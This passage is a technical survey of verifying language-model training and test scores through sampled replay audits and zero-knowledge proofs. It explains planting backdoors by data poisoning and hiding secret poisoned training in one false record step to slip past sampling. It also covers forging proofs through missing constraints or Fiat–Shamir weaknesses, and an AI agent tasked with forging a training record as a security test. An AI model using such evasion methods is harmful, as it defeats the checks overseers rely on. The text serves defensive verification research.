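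As a small security test, they gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and told it to forge a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They say they didn't conduct a full professional audit and don't claim the setup is exhaustively secure.

One failed attempt by one agent is weak evidence. A successful attack would also do far more damage than a false step that escapes sampling, because the trainer could sign any record, and even replaying every step wouldn't help. The fast version may be good enough for a public leaderboard, where cheating brings little reward. A regulator who suspects a well-funded laboratory would have good reason to ask for the slower proof.

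### ReplayAudit

*ReplayAudit* has an outside auditor do the replay. It is for clients who pay a provider to fine-tune a language model and worry that the provider will skip work or change the settings. The provider uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The provider hashes a record of each step, including the loss and the size of the weight update, and saves a complete checkpoint every few steps. After the last step, it seals the run by handing over the final hashes. The auditor chooses which steps to replay only after the run is sealed. In the full design, the choice depends on a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times. The tested version generates the random numbers locally after the seal.

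The auditor concentrates on unusual steps, scoring each step by how far its update size and change in loss are from the run's medians. In the tests, the auditor used about 80% of its replays on the 15% of steps with the highest scores and chose the rest at random from the other steps. The provider reports the update sizes and loss changes and may lie about them, but the auditor recomputes both for every step it replays.

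In one test, the developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five steps. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps and accepted the first seven, then rejected the run at step 35, where the provider had reported an update of size 0 and the replay gave 0.085. Checking all ten would still have missed the false loss, because none of them required replaying step 19.

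That audit took about 145 seconds, or 40% of the training time, although the auditor had drawn only a tenth of the steps. Each replay has to start from the previous checkpoint, and sometimes from the one before that to check the preceding loss, so the auditor replayed 34 steps to check the eight it had drawn. The auditor also checks the steps along the way, which makes detection more likely. In one set of 200-step runs with five skipped updates, an auditor who drew ten steps evenly had a 23% chance of drawing a skipped update, but a 55% chance of replaying one.

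Whether it helps to focus on unusual steps depends on how the provider cheats. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps, the developers calculated how many draws would give a 90% chance of hitting a false step directly, then timed audits of that size on an honest run.

| Type of cheating | False steps among the high-scoring 15% | Draws needed, even sampling | Draws needed, guided sampling | Change in median audit time |
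|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high, 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high, 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped, 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The developers calculated these numbers using their knowledge of the planted steps, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A provider who knows the scoring rule can also report ordinary-looking figures for its false steps. When the developers simulated this in 200-step runs, guided sampling needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for even sampling. An auditor who knows nothing about how the provider might cheat therefore has little reason to expect guided sampling to need fewer draws.

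*ReplayAudit* also slows the provider's fine-tuning. On a 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic arithmetic and record-keeping made each step take 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the arithmetic. The auditor needs the same type of accelerator and the same software as the provider.

### Hiding the damage in one step

Sampling works well against a cheater who needs many false steps. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor didn't work with 100 such documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, although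 the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

If a cheater adds one undeclared document to each of 250 steps, a verifier who replays 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of catching at least one. But in a large training run, all 250 documents could fit in a single step. A step in the main phase of Open-1B holds 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so together they would fill about 9% of that step.

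| Poisoned documents in each false step | False steps | Chance of a catch at p = 1% | p needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 92% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 25 | 22% | 11% |
| 50 | 5 | 5% | 45% |
| 250 | 1 | 1% | 95% |

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection, but their tests spread the tampering evenly, so the result doesn't apply to the bottom rows. Their soundness theorem doesn't help either, because its upper bound on the probability that k false steps pass is ε̄ᵏ, where ε̄ is at least 1 − p. With p = 1%, that bound is at least 99% for a record with one false step.

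The guarantee is even weaker if a change to the weights leaves both the projection and the optimizer state intact, because detection then depends on the one randomly chosen weight. If the cheater altered 20 weights out of a billion, a replay would detect the change once in 50 million times. Training on undeclared text normally changes far more than that, including the optimizer state, so the simple formula is probably reasonably accurate for poisoned data.

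It is less clear that poisoning a single step would work. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, with poisoned examples making up 10%, 25% or 50% of a poisoned batch and a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. The model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely. Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. These tests all repeated the poison over many steps, so they don't establish that a single update can plant a backdoor. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened the backdoor, which would favour a cheater who acts late in the run.

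However, a single false step in the record can hide any amount of training. A cheater could take the weights from before step 40,000, secretly train them on poisoned data for a thousand steps, and record the result as the outcome of step 40,000. The model then receives all thousand poisoned updates, but the record contains only one false step. The theorem accounts for the number of false steps but doesn't limit how far each one moves the weights. The certificate contains only hashes of the projected weights, so the verifier can't use it to measure how far they moved.

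A verifier who has the checkpoints can measure the jump in the weights directly. Jia and colleagues' rule of replaying the largest weight changes is easy to evade on its own, but it complements random sampling. To avoid a conspicuous jump, a cheater has to divide the change among many false steps, which random sampling is good at catching. It is unclear how small a jump can carry a backdoor, so a verifier can't yet calculate how many false steps the cheater would need.

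Donaghy and colleagues argue that a probabilistic check could miss a backdoor because planting one takes so few examples. Their alternative is for volunteers to share the work of replaying every Open-1B step, which would need coordination. If the volunteers picked steps at random, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover all 80,957 steps, because most of the later picks would repeat earlier ones. If the steps were assigned, 80,957 checks would be enough.

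Even replaying every step does not detect poison in the declared data, because a step that trains on a poisoned document from that data is genuine and passes replay. *ReplayAudit* explicitly leaves such cases out of its scope. Replay can confirm that Open-1B trained on the 332 million documents in its dataset, but someone would still have to find the 250 harmful ones.

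## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step of a training run, so a single false step can't go undetected, as it can when the verifier replays only a sample of steps. The verifier doesn't need the weights, the data or the trainer's type of GPU. The trainer has to generate the proof, which takes a very large amount of computation for language models.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version of the statement to prove. The training algorithm is public, and the prover has published commitments to a dataset and a model. The proof shows that the prover knows a dataset and a model that match these commitments, and that running the algorithm on that dataset produces that model.

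### Turning a training step into equations

Most proof systems compute in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 = 9, because 110 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 101. This arithmetic is exact, so the order of additions doesn't matter. But weights are fractions, and the field has no fractions in the ordinary sense. The usual solution, described in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is to multiply each number by a power of two and drop the remaining fraction. With a factor of 256, a weight of 0.48 becomes 122.

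The prover then writes the training step as a list of equations, called constraints. Updating the weights gives one equation per weight, and computing the gradients gives many more. A proof must cover every intermediate value in these equations, so it handles far more data than the model contains. Xia and colleagues put the total memory allocated across all layers at about 2.9 TB for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model. The step fits on one GPU only because the program processes the layers one at a time.

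The prover uses a polynomial commitment to commit to the weights, the training data and the intermediate values. A plain hash isn't enough, because the verifier will ask for values that depend on the whole list at once. For example, the list 2, 5 becomes the polynomial 2 + 3X, which equals 2 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1. At X = 4 it equals 14, which depends on both numbers. The prover can later prove the polynomial's value at any point the verifier chooses without revealing the list.

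### Checking a long sum with a few questions

Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and matrix products make up most of a training step. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up its terms. Take the function

g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y

and let x and y each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9. The prover convinces the verifier of this total as follows:

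1. The prover adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, and sends the result, 7X + 1. The verifier checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 4, and computes 7 × 4 + 1 = 29. The prover now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 29.
3. The prover sends g(4, Y), which is 8 + 13Y. The verifier checks that 8 + 21 = 29.
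4. The verifier picks another challenge, say 2, and computes 8 + 13 × 2 = 34. It compares this with g(4, 2), which is also 34, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 10. If it sends the true polynomial, 7X + 1, the verifier rejects it because 1 + 8 isn't 10. The prover therefore has to send a false polynomial, such as 8X + 1, which leads to further false messages.

| | True total, 9 | False total, 10 |
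|---|---|---|
| First message | 7X + 1 | 8X + 1 |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Value at the challenge 4 | 29 | 33 |
| Second message | 8 + 13Y | 8 + 17Y |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 8 + 21 = 29 | 8 + 25 = 33 |
| Value at the challenge 2 | 34 | 42 |
| Comparison with g(4, 2) = 34 | Accept | Reject |

The verifier accepts a false total only if a false message agrees with the true one at the verifier's challenge. The lines 8X + 1 and 7X + 1 meet only at X = 0. If the verifier had picked 0 as its first challenge, both would have given 1 and the prover could have continued honestly. Two different lines meet at most once, so in a field of 101 numbers the verifier accepts a false total at most about 2 times in 101. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, which makes the chance negligible.

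A sum of a million terms needs only 20 rounds, because each round handles one binary digit of a term's position. The prover still has to go through all the terms. In a real proof, the verifier can't compute the final value of g because g depends on secret weights, so the prover supplies that value and proves that it matches the commitment.

To check a whole matrix product, the prover and verifier turn each matrix into a polynomial, as with the list 2, 5 above, and run sumcheck at a random point. If even one entry of the product is wrong, the polynomials differ at nearly every point. Liao and colleagues use this method for the matrix operations in the forward pass, backward pass and update.

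### Looking up what equations can't express cheaply

Neural networks also contain functions, such as exponentials, that are awkward to write as sums and products. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

For a simple table of single numbers, 1, 2 and 3, suppose the computation used 2, 2 and 3. The prover commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs (0, 2 and 1 times). The verifier then picks a random number β, and the two sides check that

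1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3) = 0/(β + 1) + 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3)

If the prover had used 5, the left side would contain 1/(β + 5). No set of counts on the right could match that, except at a few values of β. The prover can turn both sides into sums and use sumcheck here too, so the verifier doesn't see the values.

A table with an entry for every possible input would often be too large, so Liao and colleagues limit each table to 65,536 entries and split the input of an exponential into five parts. Since eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ × eᵇ, the prover can look up each part separately and multiply the results.

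### Folding many proofs into one

A run of 10,000 steps produces 10,000 proofs, and the verifier would have to check them all and confirm that each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Folding moves this work to the prover. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can prove that it has checked one. The proof for a pair of steps shows that valid proofs exist for both and that the first step ends in the state where the second begins. Two of these proofs combine into a proof for four steps, and 14 rounds of pairing reduce the 10,000 proofs to one.

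As in a hash chain, the link between steps prevents a trainer from altering the weights between two proved steps.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) folds the proofs for a run that starts from public weights, first within each epoch and then across the whole run. The final proof is 4 to 6 MB, and a verifier can check it in under 0.2 seconds. *zkDL* (2023) combines proofs for different layers and steps without following the training order, which is possible because the prover has every intermediate value once training is over.

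Folding reduces the computation needed to check a proof but not to produce one, because the prover still has to prove every step and then do the folding as well.

### From logistic regression to language models

The first proofs of training covered small models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues built one for logistic regression, which has a single weight per input feature. The *zkDL* paper, from the same year, describes its system as the first for deep learning. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026), zkDL handles models with tens of millions of parameters. Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), also proves the training of deep networks.

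For some models, the proof can skip the training steps. *ZKBoost* covers XGBoost, a popular method for tables of data that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The prover takes the finished trees and proves that each split was the best one available, without rebuilding the trees inside the proof. This also lets it handle many trees in parallel. On random forests, a simpler method that also uses decision trees, this was 3 to 6 times faster than the closest earlier system. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases the proof on how close the final weights are to the optimum. That suits logistic regression, but a deep network has no single optimum to compare with.

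For language models with billions of parameters, existing provers cover only LoRA fine-tuning. The table gives the figures their developers report. Liao and colleagues, whose system is now called VeriLoRA, list commitment time separately, and the sizes in their rows are commitment sizes.

| System and model | Proving one step | Making commitments | Size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues, model size not reported | 17–31 s | Not listed separately | 4–6 MB for the run | Under 0.2 s for the run |
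| Liao and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 122 s | 156 s | 136 MB per step | 1.9 s per step |
| Liao and colleagues, 13 billion parameters (OPT) | 249 s | 554 s | 233 MB per step | 3.7 s per step |

Proving 10,000 VeriLoRA steps on one A100 would take 14 to 29 days, at 122 to 249 seconds per step. If the prover also has to redo the commitments at every step, as Liao and colleagues' description suggests, the total would be 32 to 93 days. Each of these steps trains on a single example. If proving time grows in proportion to batch size, a batch of 16 examples would increase the 14 to 29 days to 7 to 15 months. The prover can spread the steps over many GPUs once training is finished, but the total computation stays the same.

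Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, measured the system again. Proving took 38 to 253 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters and 45 to 327 seconds for one with 13 billion, depending on text length. For the smaller model, they report that proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it without a proof, well above the factor of about 1,000 that they quote from Liao and colleagues.

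The higher ratios are hard to believe because they imply that a plain step on 2,048 tokens takes about 0.02 seconds. The forward pass alone needs at least one multiplication per parameter per token, or about 1.4 × 10¹³ in total, which takes an A100 about 0.09 seconds at peak 16-bit speed. The original factor of a thousand is probably more accurate.

Verification took 12 to 47 seconds per step in these measurements, compared with the 2 to 4 seconds that Liao and colleagues report. Even 2 seconds is longer than the training step itself should take, so a verifier who was allowed to see the weights and data, and had a suitable GPU, would finish sooner by re-running the step. Without folding, such a proof keeps the weights and data secret but does not save the verifier time.

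Full training would be harder to prove than LoRA because it changes every weight at every step. With LoRA, the prover can commit to the fixed weights once and reuse that commitment throughout the run. For the 7-billion-parameter model, proving values from the commitment took about 11.5 seconds, regardless of the length of the text.

### The case for proofs at the frontier

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that such costs come from one way of building proofs and that another design could cover the largest training runs. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. They cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and estimate that their own design would add roughly 2% to 10% to the trainer's costs.

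The saving comes mainly from proving only a sample of the computation. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, the GPUs fingerprint six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device under the auditor's control also fingerprints the traffic between machines, which makes it harder for the trainer to invent a record of a run that never took place. Once the record is frozen, the auditor picks random steps and random matrix entries within them. The trainer re-runs those steps and proves that the chosen entries match the fingerprints and follow from their inputs.

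The proof also represents the GPU's actual 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, including rounding, instead of a fixed-point version. This takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. Rounded sums depend on the order of addition, so sumcheck no longer works in its usual form, and the proof checks individual entries instead.

For each matrix product, the auditor picks 4,605 entries to check. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.01% are wrong, the auditor finds any just 37% of the time. Sampled replay has the same weakness, but here it applies within a step as well as between steps.

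The number of steps an auditor can check is also small. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a full proof of one step needs 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints and that a GPU can prove about a million per second. One step therefore takes about 7,200 GPU-hours, or 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs. They estimate that the whole training run takes around 10 million GPU-hours, so a proof budget of 1% of that would cover about 14 full steps. If the auditor picks 14 steps at random, the chance of hitting a false one reaches 95% only if at least about a fifth of the run is false. Checking a single layer takes far less compute, so the auditor can cover more steps, but that check can miss an error elsewhere in the same step.

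The argument also depends on several assumptions:

- Training repeats exactly on the same hardware at little cost. The estimate of 1.6% to 8.2% comes from tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Large runs often split individual matrices across GPUs, and the existing deterministic settings for that cost 64% to 89% of the communication bandwidth.
- The auditor can match raw network traffic to the trainer's intermediate results. No stable format for this exists yet, and the device can't see traffic between GPUs inside one machine.
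- The auditor can tell cheating from hardware faults. A run of this size would contain something like 100 to 1,000 silent errors in which a chip flips a bit.
- Someone can prove the backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic. Nobody has done this even for a model with a million parameters, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call it the riskiest item on their list of 13 open problems.
- The run is the pre-training of a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Both are now common at the frontier.

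They expect a working proof of concept within about 36 months if several research communities coordinate. They have tested some components, such as deterministic training, but the proving costs are estimates, and nobody has built the design that the title calls "possible". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is more cautious. Its main plan is to re-run random samples in isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback "if and when they mature".

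### When the proved computation isn't the real one

Except in designs like this last one, the proof covers a fixed-point version of the training. If a laboratory trains in fixed-point arithmetic from the start, the proof covers the real run, but the model may differ slightly from one trained in ordinary arithmetic. Melissaris and colleagues found that fixed-point XGBoost stayed within 1% of the accuracy of the standard version. Akgül and colleagues report that perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3%. Such differences matter when the claimed advantage is small, as with method A's lead of 1.2 percentage points over method B in the first section. If the laboratory instead trains in ordinary arithmetic and later proves a fixed-point re-run, the proof covers different weights from those the laboratory tested.

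Recent theoretical work tries to prove approximate computations directly. Bitan and colleagues (2026) published a version of sumcheck that tolerates small errors, and *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended it to whole computations made of layers of additions and multiplications. The honest prover passes if its answer is within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact result, and any prover whose answer is off by more than a larger distance Δ almost certainly fails.

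The usual argument that sumcheck is sound fails when the verifier tolerates rounding error. It relies on exact arithmetic, where a false message almost never agrees with the true one at a random point. If the two only have to be close, a dishonest prover could shrink its error a little in every round until it falls within the tolerance. Das and colleagues prevent this by restricting the challenges to special complex numbers and working backwards from the last check to set the error allowed at each one.

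The analysis of approximate sumcheck requires precision that grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Training is a very deep computation because every step builds on the one before, so the method looks difficult to apply to a long run in 16-bit arithmetic. The work is purely theoretical so far, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that approximate sumcheck could eventually reduce their largest source of proving overhead by a factor of 10 to 100.

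### A missing equation

A proof guarantees only the equations that its developers wrote down. Fixed-point programs often have to divide by a constant to bring a product back to the right scale, and a finite field has no division with remainder. The prover therefore supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the equations check that they fit together. To divide 47 by 10 modulo 101, they require

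47 = 10q + r

Dividing 47 by 10 gives a quotient q = 4 and a remainder r = 7. However, q = 9 and r = 58 also satisfy the equation 10q + r = 47 modulo 101, because 90 + 58 = 148, which is 47 modulo 101. The developers must therefore add a check that r lies between 0 and 9. They must also add a range check on q, because q = 35 and r = 0 would still pass, since 350 is also 47 modulo 101. If either check is missing, the prover can choose a false quotient and still produce a valid proof.

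Melissaris and colleagues say that earlier proofs of training and inference had gaps of this kind, which let a cheating prover exploit such overflows. Xue and colleagues report that attackers have used missing constraints in deployed zero-knowledge systems to forge transactions. Xia and colleagues recently found that the version of a machine-learning prover they were testing accepted proofs after they had altered the model's weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the statement it proved. That prover covers a model's outputs rather than its training, but a training proof must also tie the weights to the statement it proves.

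Developers also have a reason to remove checks. In the programs that Xue and colleagues studied, which prove the outputs of models, up to 48.7% of the constraints were redundant checks. Their tool removed a quarter of all constraints on average and cut proving time by a third. But a redundant check may become necessary once another is removed. Suppose the equations require x + y = 10 and check that both x and y lie between 0 and 10. Either range check follows from the other two conditions, so a developer could safely drop one. If the developer dropped both, x could be 50 and y could be −40. The tool looks for such circular reasoning before it removes anything.

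A verifier has to trust the translation of training code into equations, or have someone audit it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training generally don't hide the training procedure, because the public verification program contains it. This is a drawback for companies with trade secrets, but it helps outsiders find mistakes. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the procedure private, so the auditor knows that the trainer followed a fixed description but not what the description contains. The framework paper also notes that VeriML and zkMLaaS prove only randomly chosen parts of the training. A reader should check which steps a "zero-knowledge proof of training" covers.

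Like replay, a zero-knowledge proof still verifies if the laboratory put test questions in the committed dataset. Unlike in replay, the verifier can't read the data to look for them, so the laboratory would also have to prove that the dataset excludes them. Melissaris and colleagues describe this kind of additional proof for copyrighted material.

### Challenges without a verifier

Sumcheck as described above needs a verifier who picks random challenges during the proof. To produce a certificate that anyone can check later, most systems instead use the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover computes each challenge by hashing all the earlier messages. Security then depends on the prover being unable to predict or steer the hash.

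In the example with the false total, a prover that knows in advance that the first challenge will be 4 can send 79X + 16. Modulo 101, the values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, as the false claim requires, and the value at 4 is 29, the true one. The prover can then answer every later question honestly, and the verifier accepts the false total of 10. A program can allow this attack if it leaves an important message out of the hash, because the prover can then change that message after learning the challenge.

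The prover can also make as many attempts as it likes in private. With a 2 in 101 chance of success, it would need about 50 attempts on average, so a field of 101 numbers would be too small. A field with 2²⁵⁴ elements makes guessing infeasible.

Careful programming and a large field may still not prevent forged proofs. Khovratovich and colleagues showed in 2025 that a proof system can be sound with a live verifier but still accept false statements after the Fiat–Shamir step. Their attack uses a specially constructed program, so it doesn't show that proofs of ordinary training programs are forgeable. But it gives a verifier good reason to insist on a training program that the prover didn't design alone, or to supply the random challenges live when the stakes are high.

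## Proving a test score: zero-knowledge inference and trusted hardware

The laboratory still has to test the model that a certified training run produces, and the test score needs its own certificate. Testing requires less computation than training because it has no backward pass or weight updates. The laboratory can prove cryptographically that the answers came from the model, or run the test in a protected part of a processor that signs the result.

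### What a proof of inference states

Running a finished model to get an output is called inference. A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. In the usual arrangement, which Wang (2025) describes in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights and returns a proof with every answer. The user checks the proof against the commitment and learns nothing about the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) lists two kinds of fraud that such a proof should prevent: quietly using a cheaper model, and returning an output that the advertised model didn't compute.

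A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In the simplest setting, the program always picks the token with the highest logit. The prover shows that each layer's output follows from the committed weights and the previous layer's output, using the same sumcheck and lookup methods as for training. It then shows that each token in the answer had the highest logit. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that when one token of an answer was changed after the proof was made, the verifier rejected it at this last check.

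Running the model once over the finished text gives the logits at every position, so a single proof can cover a whole answer. Proving each new token separately would require a new pass over all the text up to that token. For a text of 512 tokens, those passes would process 131,328 tokens in total, about 256 times as many as the single pass.

A valid proof doesn't show that the model is as capable as its size suggests. Xia and colleagues describe an attack by Gong and colleagues (2026) in which the provider keeps a large model's architecture but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof still verifies. A score obtained this way would be genuine, but it would mislead a reader who took it for the score of a normally trained 1-billion-parameter model.

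### What the proofs cost

zkLLM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system for large language models. It proves a pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds (a little over 13 minutes), or 0.39 seconds per token. The table shows this and later figures, which Xia and colleagues collected from the developers of each system. The last one comes from a company's blog post that has had no peer review.

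| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 0.68 s | Server without a GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.34–0.47 s | Servers without a GPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 0.69–0.94 s | Servers without a GPU |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 0.30 s | Server without a GPU |
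| Attestable (company blog) | Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 0.019 s | One H100 GPU |

Outside measurements match some of these figures better than others. Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on Gemma 3 and got 57 tokens per minute, close to the 64 its developers report for that setting. Their measurements of zkLLM imply about 25.5 minutes for 2,048 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is almost twice the published time for a model nearly twice that size. They don't treat this as a replication because they used a revised version of the code and different hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports only 388 seconds (about 6.5 minutes) for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model.

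The proving time per token also depends on the length of the text. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a DeepProve proof for the smallest GPT-2 took 104 seconds for 16 tokens, which is 6.5 seconds per token. Going from 4 to 32 tokens made the proofs only about 1.8 times slower, so most of the proving time at these lengths is fixed.

Suppose each of the 1,000 test questions, together with its answer, comes to 512 tokens. At zkLLM's rate, proving all the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model would take

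1,000 × 512 × 0.39 s = 199,680 s

or about 55 hours on one GPU. Comparing methods A and B requires two such tests.

The newest systems would cut this time a lot if their figures hold up. *Sable* (2026) reports that proving takes about 23 milliseconds per token for a text of roughly 4,000 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as inference. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, proving one such text costs 6.4 cents, or 4.4 cents per text when one proof covers four. Proving a thousand answers of that length would cost $44 to $64, which most laboratories could afford.

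### Checking a sample of the answers

The laboratory can also prove only some of its answers. It first publishes a hash of all 1,000, and the verifier then picks at random which ones it must prove. To raise its score by 1.2 points, the laboratory has to falsify 12 answers. If the verifier checks 220, the chance of missing all 12 is

C(988, 220) / C(1,000, 220) ≈ 5%

so the verifier catches the laboratory about 95% of the time. At zkLLM's rate, the 220 proofs take about 12 hours.

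The verifier can check fewer answers by considering which ones the laboratory would want to falsify. If the laboratory inflated A's score by reporting wrong answers as right, the false answers are among the 612 reported as right for A, and checking 135 of those gives the same 95% chance of detection. The laboratory could instead report 12 of B's right answers as wrong, which would put them among B's 400 wrong answers. A verifier who checks 22% of both lists, 223 answers in all, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 12 false answers, however they are split between the lists.

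Sampling works much better for test answers than for training steps, because one false step in a training record can hide any amount of secret training, while one false answer changes the score by only 0.1 points. A laboratory that falsifies so few answers that sampling is unlikely to catch it barely raises its score.

*Seal, Then Sample* applies sampling within a single answer. The prover commits to the intermediate results at 47 points in the computation, and the verifier chooses which stretches between those points the prover must prove. On TinyLlama, a small language model, proving five random stretches took 22% as long as proving all of them, but had only an 11% chance of including a particular false one. If the laboratory falsified one stretch in each of 12 answers, a verifier who checked all 1,000 answers this way would catch the laboratory about 76% of the time. Fully proving 220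 of the answers would take about the same time and catch the laboratory 95% of the time.

The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks even less of each computation. The prover commits to all the values inside the network and reveals only those along one path through it. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and verifying takes 12.4 milliseconds, but the guarantee now depends on more than cryptographic assumptions.

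Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use sampling to audit commercial models that customers can reach only over the internet. The auditor sends queries that look like those of ordinary customers, and asks for proofs only after receiving the answers. A provider who wants to save money has to cheat on many queries, so the auditor needs few proofs. In their example, the provider cheats on 10% of queries and an audit exposes a false answer only 1% of the time. The number of queries needed for a 95% chance of detection is then

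ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

This number doesn't grow with the size of the service, and Guo and colleagues put the overhead at about 1% or less for a service that handles billions of queries a day.

They allow for such a low detection rate because they don't require exact arithmetic. The provider runs its model in the usual floating-point format and commits to the logits. For an audited query, it proves how far those logits are from the ones the claimed model would give in full precision, given the same token choices. Ordinary rounding produces small differences. A substitute model usually produces much larger ones, and cruder arithmetic spreads the differences out more, so the auditor compares their whole distribution over many queries.

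These assumptions suit a provider trying to save money better than a laboratory trying to raise its test score. The laboratory knows which questions belong to the test and needs to cheat on only 1.2% of them. If an audit had a 1% chance of detecting each faked answer, auditing all 1,000 answers would expose the laboratory only 11% of the time. A made-up answer should stand out more than one from a slightly cheaper model, so the real detection rate is probably higher, but an exact proof avoids the problem.

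### A proof of training that skips the training

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call their system a zero-knowledge proof of training, but it proves something closer to a test score. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, usually the model's loss, and the range of values that counts as a pass.
2. The trainer fixes the program that computes this measure and commits to the model's weights.
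3. The auditor then picks the texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts, reports the value and proves that the committed weights produce it.

The trainer has to commit to the weights before seeing the texts, so it can't adapt the model to them. This is an advantage over certifying a score on a public benchmark. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, had already combined proofs of individual outputs into a certificate that a model with fixed private weights reaches a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. The trainer may have trained on those inputs.

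The proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, so proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues report that proving one text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds with 13 billion. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model. For models the size of A and B, proving 1,000 texts would take an estimated 11 to 16 hours, and proving 220 would take about 3 hours.

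Liang and colleagues calculated those times by adding up the times for separate operations according to each model's structure. They timed the main operations on made-up data of the right dimensions and estimated some of the other times from fitted curves. They don't report a complete proof for a real model, so the true times could be longer.

They compare their system with Kaizen, which takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. But the two systems prove different things, so the comparison doesn't show that proving training has become fast.

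| | Step-by-step proof of training | zkLLMPoT |
|---|---|---|
| Establishes that the model came from the declared data and procedure | Yes | No |
| Establishes how well the model does on new texts | No | Yes, for the texts the auditor picks |
| Stops a trainer from passing with a stolen model | Yes, if the proof begins from a fresh random model | No |
| What the cost grows with | Number of training steps | Number and length of the test texts |

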